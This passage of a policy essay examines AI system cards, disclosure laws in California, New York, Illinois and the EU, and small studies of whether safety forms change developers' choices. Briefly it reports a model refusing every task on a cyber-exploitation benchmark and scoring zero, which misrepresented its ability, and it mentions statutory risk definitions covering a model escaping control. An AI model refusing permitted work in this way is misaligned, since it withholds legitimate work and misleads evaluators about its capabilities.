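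Developers have since done some of this. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states in each section whether it tested the version with the extra safeguards or the one without. SpaceXAI reports Grok 4.5's hacking ability without safeguards and its refusals with them, but the results come from different tests, so readers cannot see how much the safeguards reduce that ability. It reports scores for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge only with safeguards on. Any refusal would lower these scores and make the model look less dangerous, although with scores of 91% and 87% there can't have been many refusals.

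The same card shows how much the treatment of refusals matters. Its first version compared models on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. Grok 4.5 came first of three with 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 0.0% because it had refused every task. Six days later, SpaceXAI's revised *Model Card* (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1%, taken from tests without safeguards. It also added two stronger models, and Grok 4.5 was now third of six. The first version did explain the zero in a footnote, but anyone who looked only at the chart would have concluded that Opus 4.8 could not exploit the flaws at all.

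Outside testing could correct for some of this, but developers often disclose little about it in their cards. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of late 2025, many cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and left out their methods. Google DeepMind often did not name them. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those admitted before a launch rarely had more than a few weeks and often only days. Their contracts were confidential, and they depended on the developer's goodwill for future access. Readers who learn only that "external experts" tested a model cannot tell how long the testing lasted.

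Some of this rests on the experience of Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test or audit AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. They accept that some details would help attackers and should stay secret, but they doubt that this explains most of the gaps. Some of the better reporting they wanted does exist, such as SecureBio's dated account of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

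### Length

The cards of 2026 differ enormously in length, which makes page counts a tempting measure of effort.

| Card | Date in 2026 | Last page listed in the contents | Pages on child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 316 | About two |
| Grok 4.5 | July 14 | 22 | Less than one |
| Grok 4.5, revised | July 20 | 27 | Less than one |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 210 | About two |

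A very short card is a sign that something is missing. Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no detailed red-teaming results, and Bankston called it "meager". Otherwise, length is a poor guide. SpaceXAI added five pages when it revised its card, including tests of circuit design and 3D modelling, but all five came before the safety chapters, which stayed at about eight pages.

Anthropic's card shrank by about a hundred pages between June and September. Roughly 70 of those came from the part on the model's conduct and honesty, while child safety kept its two pages. A reader cannot tell from the page count whether Anthropic tested less, wrote more concisely or moved material into its separate risk reports. Much of a long card may also repeat earlier ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the June card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, skipped parts that had changed little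 since the cards for three earlier models.

Long cards are also hard for both writers and readers to check. A day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that the card had attributed to that model but that came from another one. Nobody can read 300 pages on launch day before deciding whether to use the model. Mahajan and the co-author were embarrassed at how long they took to notice that the Pro versions had no cards, and urged more people outside the companies to read each card in full within days.

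### The replies

Companies have answered the complaints about timing more often than those about content. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about Grok 4, but its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said without giving results that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

These replies are partly convincing. A company can run tests, discuss the results and change a model without publishing anything, so a missing card does not prove that nobody tested the model. But the replies also support much of the critics' case. If a company based its launch decision on the tests and produced the card later, the card was not the checkpoint. And when the company's assurance is the only evidence of testing, outsiders have to take the most important part on trust, which Brundage and colleagues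 compare to companies "checking their own homework".

A broader reply is that critics could find most of these faults only because developers had published documents or promised to. Simula took the sevenfold figure from Anthropic's card. Google's failure to report made news because Google had pledged to do so, and the missing documentation for GPT-5.4 Pro was noticeable because GPT-5.4 Thinking had a card. Critics had no document to examine for Grok 4, so Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, could only ask publicly which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

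One fault in the June card may have prompted a change to the product, which came soon afterward. Anthropic had added a safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI models. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and readers were quoting the passage online the same day. Simula later listed the covert safeguard among its criticisms. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an older model and notifies users of its apps when that happens. Anthropic recorded the change in the card but gave no reason there.

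The hidden safeguard was already in the product when the public first read about it, as the critics would expect. But without the card, users might never have learned of it.

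## The case that published documents make developers answerable to others

A published safety report is a public statement that other people can compare with what the company did. A regulator can fine the company for a false claim, and an employee who sees the company break a promise can report a specific breach. Supporters of documentation can therefore accept much of what the critics say, including that a company may well write its report after deciding to launch and may play down the worst results.

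California law now requires developers to follow their safety policies, but it did not when xAI broke its own in 2025 by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, so critics could do little except complain. On this third view, documentation works when someone outside the company has both the written claim and the power to act on it, so how well it works depends a good deal on what the laws require.

### Trust but verify

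The reasoning behind the American laws comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had no settled norms for disclosing how they build and test their models. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies publish this information and independent parties check it. The approach also included legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release.

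One of their precedents is the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's law, uses the same comparison to justify transparency reports. Like the tobacco companies, AI developers know more about their products than anyone else does. But the tobacco companies had already done the research they hid, and a duty to disclose achieves less when a company has not run the test.

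A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, restated the argument in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, governments that regulate early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. On this account, a safety document can be useful even if it has no effect on the model it describes, because it helps lawmakers deal with the next model.

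Singer and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. They call California's law a first step and want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Their support for the approach is not independent confirmation, because Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report. Of the other Carnegie writers, one has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

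### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026 to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

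Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer could complete it without testing the model.

Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They may put these summaries in a system card. A card published at launch meets the deadline, although nobody outside the company has had a chance to read it. Giving the model to outside testers before launch does not count as deployment, so developers can have it evaluated before the report is due.

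The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company that ignored its framework before 2026 was only breaking a promise, but doing so now breaks the law, even if everything in its system card is true.

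The law does not specify the thresholds, however, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to keep its framework vague and make fewer commitments it could break. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would expose a company that lowered its standards to suit a particular launch, but it would not prevent the launch, and the justification could appear weeks afterward.

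A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception should protect a developer that reports a careful test and turns out to be wrong, but not one that claims a test it never ran.

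Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, starting in 2027.

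Staff may be better placed than regulators to notice a false document. Under SB 53, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a review described in its framework can therefore report a breach of the law without proving that the model is dangerous. The law does not protect contractors, because late amendments removed them. According to the Assembly committee, this leaves out third parties such as red-teamers and auditors.

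Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York

New York came closer to a rule that could stop a launch. In June 2025, the state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The National Law Review explained that critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people.

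Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated a further amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law and dropped the ban on deploying a dangerous model. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

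The revised Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same thresholds, framework, transparency report and rule against misleading statements as California's law. It differs in some details that matter for accountability. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can add reporting rules without new legislation. However, the Act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

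In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but contains nothing about the model's safety. The state does not require companies to file, before deployment, the safety documents that child-safety groups or AI researchers have been asking for.

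### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires the independent audits that California dropped from SB 53. An earlier version of the California bill required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them to meet objections. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

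The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies.

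The auditor's report states whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is true of compliance. An auditor could discover that a company had falsely claimed to review its safeguards before a launch, which an outside reader of the system card probably could not. But the audit does not assess whether the thresholds are sensible or whether a particular model is safe to release, so a company could set a weak standard and receive a clean report. Audits are also annual, so the auditor may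 be examining a launch from many months earlier.

Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

The other duties largely follow California and New York. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, sets the same maximum penalties as New York, and will require large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. These developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help others verify the claims. The framework duty does not begin until 2028, but the text gives no such delay for transparency reports, so for a year Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does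 not yet require. This should cause little trouble for companies that already have a framework for California.

### The European Union

European law relies more on a regulator than on the public. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation covering the model's design, training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. On request, the provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data.

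Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also consider other measures, such as the model's capabilities or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and independent scientists can alert it to models below the threshold that may pose systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

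A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the European market. In it, they describe the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria.

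The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. So even in Europe, the regulator may get the full report three weeks after users get the model.

The Model Report is still stronger than a Californian transparency report in one respect. The AI Office should receive the reasoning behind the launch largely unredacted, while California asks for summaries, which the developer can redact. Officials can therefore ask why a company interpreted a result one way and not another, which is difficult with a summary. The public sees less, because the Code calls for publishing only a summarised version of the report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

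The AI Office does not approve models before launch, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand safeguards, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A fine that large could influence a release decision, while a $1 million fine probably would not.

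### What must be ready before launch

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the Assembly committee's account. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

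Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill did not account for where people used a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

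The table compares the current laws with the two abandoned versions.

| Law | What the largest developers must have ready by launch | Must an authority approve the launch? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Published framework and transparency report | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
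| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Transparency report and filed disclosure statement; framework from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Technical documentation and Model Report, or an interim report | No, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
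| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Risk assessment and safeguards | No, but a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, since replaced | Written safety protocol | No, but a similar ban | $10 million, then $30 million |

None of these laws would have made an official sign off on each launch. Even under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to challenge that judgment. But under a ban, if a company's own assessment had found a serious and uncontrolled danger, it would have been evidence that releasing the model was illegal. Under SB 53, a company can find such a danger, report it accurately and launch the model without breaking the Act, as long as its framework allows the launch.

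The main weakness of accountability as a substitute for a checkpoint is that the American laws let the developer decide how much danger is too much, although they punish it for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules. The developer may still hold back for fear of bad publicity, lawsuits under other laws or stricter legislation, but the strength of those pressures depends on people outside the company reading the document and objecting.

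The federal government has something closer to a review before launch. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Models and harms that the laws leave out

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but would fall below the threshold in all three American states. An image model from a small studio would be far below both thresholds. During the debate on SB 53, business groups complained that the bill targeted large companies when the danger came from capable models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions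 each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

California makes no exception for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so the developer of a downloadable frontier model must produce the same report as the developer of a closed one. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model, provided that they publish the weights and details of the architecture and use. They still have to summarise their training data, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

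The EU does not require a written record of testing for open models below the systemic-risk threshold. This exemption has a reasonable basis, because outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. But they can do so only after its release, when the developer can no longer recall it, so the exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most.

The American laws largely exclude model hosts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition of a frontier developer leaves out companies that only host, license or build on other people's models. A platform such as Civitai would therefore have no duty under the Act to collect a safety document before listing a model, although Thorn's plan makes hosts the gatekeepers.

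The largest gap for child safety is the definition of harm. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that helps offenders make sexual images of children does enormous harm but does not fit this definition.

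A large developer could therefore publish a transparency report that complies with SB 53 and never mentions child safety. The prohibition on misleading statements has the same limit, so it would not apply to a developer's false claim that its image model could not generate CSAM, although consumer protection law might. Several children's organisations, including Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute, supported SB 53 anyway.

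In Europe, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public safety and fundamental rights. The Code requires every signatory to assess four narrower risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory should also look for other systemic risks, but whether it treats child sexual abuse as one depends partly on its own analysis.

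California protects children from some AI products through separate laws. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to prevent them from producing sexually explicit material for minors and to remind young users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Operators must also publish or report certain information about suicide and self-harm. These rules apply to products in use and do not require a developer to answer child-safety questions before it releases a model.

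### Cost, secrecy and compelled speech

Industry groups have argued that reporting duties divert staff from safety work. The AI Alliance, which represents AI companies and researchers, said that the RAISE Act would create a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" and that developers might not offer advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. This criticism was of the 2025 bill, before the amendment removed the ban and reduced the fines. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

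The cost argument is weak for the largest developers. Anthropic told California lawmakers that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure to gain an advantage. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a rule that matches its existing practice costs it less than it costs a rival starting from nothing. But Latham & Watkins, whose clients have to pay for compliance, also expects companies that comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Smaller frontier developers have to write only the basic report and any incident reports. The penalty for a paperwork error cannot exceed $1 million and must reflect the severity of the violation.

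Disclosure is harder to balance against protecting trade secrets. The same California business groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries held by the state. They also thought it would be safer to exempt sensitive information entirely than to make companies justify each redaction. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

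This answers much of the objection, but it can make claims harder to check. The details an outsider would need, such as the test questions or the way a safeguard works, are often the ones a company has good reason to withhold. A reader may be left with a conclusion and a note explaining why the evidence is missing. The Illinois audits are a sensible response, because an independent auditor can read the full version without making it public.

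The objection about compelled speech is specific to the United States, where the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer could argue that the likelihood of a catastrophe is just as contested, and that the state cannot make it publish an opinion on the subject.

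Defenders of the laws can reply that courts generally allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the burden is reasonable. The release date, the supported languages and the involvement of outside testers fit that description. It is less certain that the risk assessments do. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise assessments it made under its own framework and doesn't dictate the conclusions, which should make the duty easier to defend than the social media law. But the state defines catastrophic risk, and a large developer that considers such risk far-fetched still has to write about it.

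## Does filling in a safety form change what developers and users do?

Thorn and All Tech Is Human expect developers who have to answer child-safety questions to find problems and fix them before launch. For that to happen, a developer must notice a risk, write it down, change the model because of it and, if the change takes time, delay or cancel the release. Five studies published between 2020 and 2025 test parts of this sequence, mostly with forms about fairness and privacy. They provide some evidence that documents help people notice risks and write about them. None followed a model through to release.

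### Noticing a risk

For the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a project with several ethical problems built in. The client was a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave the engineers 171 sample photographs, chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. A system trained on such photographs would probably work worse for women and people who are not white.

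Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which describes a dataset the way a model card describes a model. According to the datasheet, the pictures were mostly of white men, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. All 23 engineers had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud. Boyd asked about ethics only at the end of the interview that followed.

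Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. Four of those seven did so while reading the datasheet. But the groups were small, and if the datasheet had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Another seven engineers named a problem only when Boyd asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, 22 of the 23 had named at least one. Boyd concludes that just asking engineers may help a lot, but warns that if the questions are the same every time, engineers could start answering "no" out of habit. Thorn's plan has developers answer the same questions for each new model.

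Boyd's engineers read a form that someone else had filled in, whereas Thorn's questions are for the people who built the model. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to Thorn's in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They asked 14 employees of a large technology company to answer 51 datasheet questions about data they had recently worked with. The employees did not connect the questions with preventing harm until interviewers prompted them, and some needed more than one prompt. When asked whether there were tasks the data should not be used for, five gave some version of "no".

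Some of the 14 participants did find the exercise useful, and one said it had made them think about their other datasets. Heger and colleagues caution that they were not evaluating datasheets. They had no comparison group, and they sent all the questions at once in a 15-page document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each one.

Both studies included a question about whether anyone had analysed the data's potential impact on the people in it. One of Boyd's engineers was skimming the datasheet and repeating "don't care", but then saw that the answer to this question was "No" and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A data scientist in the other study, who had to write the answer, objected to "speculating on potential impact". Two people are very little evidence, but the contrast suggests that an awkward answer may affect a reader more than its author. If so, a form would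 work best when someone else, such as a host's reviewer, has to read it before release. Readers can also take false comfort from a form. Another of Boyd's engineers took the datasheet's existence as a sign that some concerns had already "been aired".

### Writing it down

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested whether reminders during development improve the documentation people write. Their tool, DocML, displays the sections of a model card beside the data scientist's code. It explains what belongs in each section and, when the user exports the card, warns them about any sections that are still empty.

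Sixteen data scientists took part, eight of them using DocML, and all had been told about model cards beforehand. They had about 20 minutes to choose one of two models and complete its documentation, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Three of the eight with DocML wrote about ethics, noting for example that the model used race and ethnicity. None of the other eight did, and they wrote mainly about how the model was built and how well it performed. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) found that developers generally do the same.

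This result is also fragile. Because of a technical fault, one of the three people who wrote about ethics could not use DocML until the end of the second task. Even without that problem, chance alone would put all three in the same group one time in five. The tool also did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three mismatches between the card and the code. The eight people with DocML corrected nine in total, and the eight without it corrected ten.

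Someone can also document that a model uses race without deciding that it shouldn't. Bhat and colleagues compared the documents and how people worked on them, but did not measure whether anyone changed a model because of what they had written.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *RiskRAG* that most risk sections on Hugging Face are copied from other cards, so a developer can complete one without thinking about the model. They built a system, RiskRAG, that drafts the section automatically from similar models' cards and reports of real incidents. It lists risks for particular uses and suggests ways to reduce them. In a first study, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the ordinary card. The study tested developers as readers of these documents, so it does not show whether an automatic draft makes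 a card's author think harder or lets them skip the thinking.

### Changing a choice

In a second study, Rao and colleagues examined whether the reports affected which model people chose. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a system that had labelled a Black couple "gorillas", along with the risk information for both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice with different pairs of models, once with the risk sections from the original cards and once with RiskRAG's reports.

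After reading RiskRAG's reports, developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them when they explained their choice, and designers named more risks. The media professionals' improvement was too small to rule out chance.

RiskRAG's reports led only slightly more participants to change their choice of model than the ordinary cards did. Among developers, 82% switched after reading the reports and 76% after reading the cards, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. Most participants switched whichever document they read, but all of them had also just read about an incident. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without a document, so it is unclear how much of the switching was due to the documents. Rao and colleagues had also paired models with similar strengths and risks, so switching did not necessarily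 mean choosing a safer model.

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more careful thought, and some of the participants' comments support that interpretation. Confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Four of Boyd's engineers, all of whom had a datasheet, said they would look for a different dataset. The one engineer who considered stopping the project had no datasheet. Many were worried about privacy and consent, but only two suggested doing anything about it. The project was imaginary, so none of them had to carry out a plan or explain it to a client.

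### What fuller cards do to downloads

Of the five groups of researchers, only Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested how documentation affects people who were not taking part in an exercise. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then measured how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed. They estimated the effect as the difference between the two groups' changes, which removes any rise or fall common to all the models.

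The researchers added the model cards in two batches in November 2022. Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2%, while those of the comparison group rose by 2.4%. A week later, downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of its comparison group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. They also acknowledge that the sample was small. Fuller cards may attract users, but the evidence comes from 16 models.

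If fuller cards raise downloads, developers have a selfish reason to write them. But Liang and colleagues added whole cards at once, so it is unclear whether users responded to the practical information or to frankness about the model's limits. A developer who wants downloads could expand the instructions and say little about the risks. A thorough card could also help spread an open-weight image model that can produce CSAM, if the developer describes that risk but does not fix it.

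If frank cards lower downloads, honest developers lose users to rivals who leave the section blank. The drop in confidence among the developers Rao and colleagues studied suggests this may happen, although those developers still had to choose one of the two models. A host could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring everyone to complete the section, as Thorn proposes, but developers could then move to a less demanding host.

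### From an exercise to a launch date

The table shows how far each study went.

| Study | Noticing a risk | Writing it down | Changing the model | Delaying or cancelling a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 7 of 11 with a datasheet, 4 of 12 without | Not measured | Spoken plans only | One engineer considered stopping an imaginary project |
| Heger and colleagues | Interviews, with no comparison group | Often brief answers, with no comparison group | Not measured | Not measured |
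| Bhat and colleagues | Not measured separately | 3 of 8 with the tool wrote about ethics, none of 8 without | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rao and colleagues | Developers and designers named more risks | Only in explanations of a choice | Choice between existing models only | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Not measured | A researcher wrote the cards | Not measured; tracked downloads | Not measured |

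Small experiments like these can show that a form can direct someone's attention, but they cannot reliably measure how often it does. They are even less suited to detecting rare events. If a safety form stopped one launch in twenty, which would be a valuable result, a study of eight teams filling it in would still have about a two-in-three chance of including no stopped launches.

The exercises also leave out most of what makes it hard to stop a launch. The engineers in Boyd's study received the same $40 gift card whether they objected or not. In a company, an engineer who reports a problem a week before launch may be asking colleagues to miss a deadline and managers to give up revenue. One employee told Heger and colleagues, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." One of Boyd's engineers said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your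 job." So people are probably more willing to object in a study than at work, and a company that wants its form to influence launches would have to protect or reward people who give unwelcome answers.

In other ways, the exercises may understate what a form can do. Boyd's engineers had 25 minutes, and retraining a large model takes far longer. A single session also cannot show the benefit that Thorn and All Tech Is Human expect for a developer's next model. The two organizations' questions are more concrete than a heading such as "ethical considerations", so they may be harder to answer without checking.

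A large model host could run a much better test by putting the child-safety questions to a random selection of developers before they publish, then counting how many changed their files, postponed the release or withdrew the model. Liang and colleagues have called for larger randomised studies of model cards, though they were thinking mainly of downloads and other effects on users. Such a trial would be less informative about closed models, because their developers launch only a few each year and do not need a host's permission.

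## Have written safety findings changed what was released?

The experiments on safety forms ended before anyone had a product to launch, so the rest of the evidence comes from real releases. Since 2025, OpenAI has postponed one model and cancelled another, while Anthropic has launched one with extra safeguards, kept one from the general public and postponed its newest. Both companies gave safety as the reason. These changes are easy to confirm, but it is much harder to show that a document caused any of them.

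### Separating the finding from the document

Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds that it gives real help with a dangerous task, and adds a filter before launch. The developer might have added the filter even if nobody had written the result down. A rule may also have required the filter, such as a line in the company's safety framework that covers any model with that ability. An internal memo or public system card records the result and perhaps the rule, but that document changed the release only if the developer would probably have launched something different without it.

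No one can rerun a launch without its safety findings to see what would change, but dates help show whether the findings had an effect. A card finished after the release decision did not inform it, although a company that knows it will have to publish its results may be more careful from the start. The evidence that a rule influenced a release is stronger if the company published the rule before the test and then followed it. Other useful evidence includes how the company treated a similar model with better results, what insiders think would have happened otherwise, and whether the company lost anything by making the change.

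SecureBio's finding clearly led OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra, but the written document may deserve little of the credit, because SecureBio could have reported the finding by phone. A written report is easier to share within a large company and harder to forget, though it is difficult to say how much that mattered.

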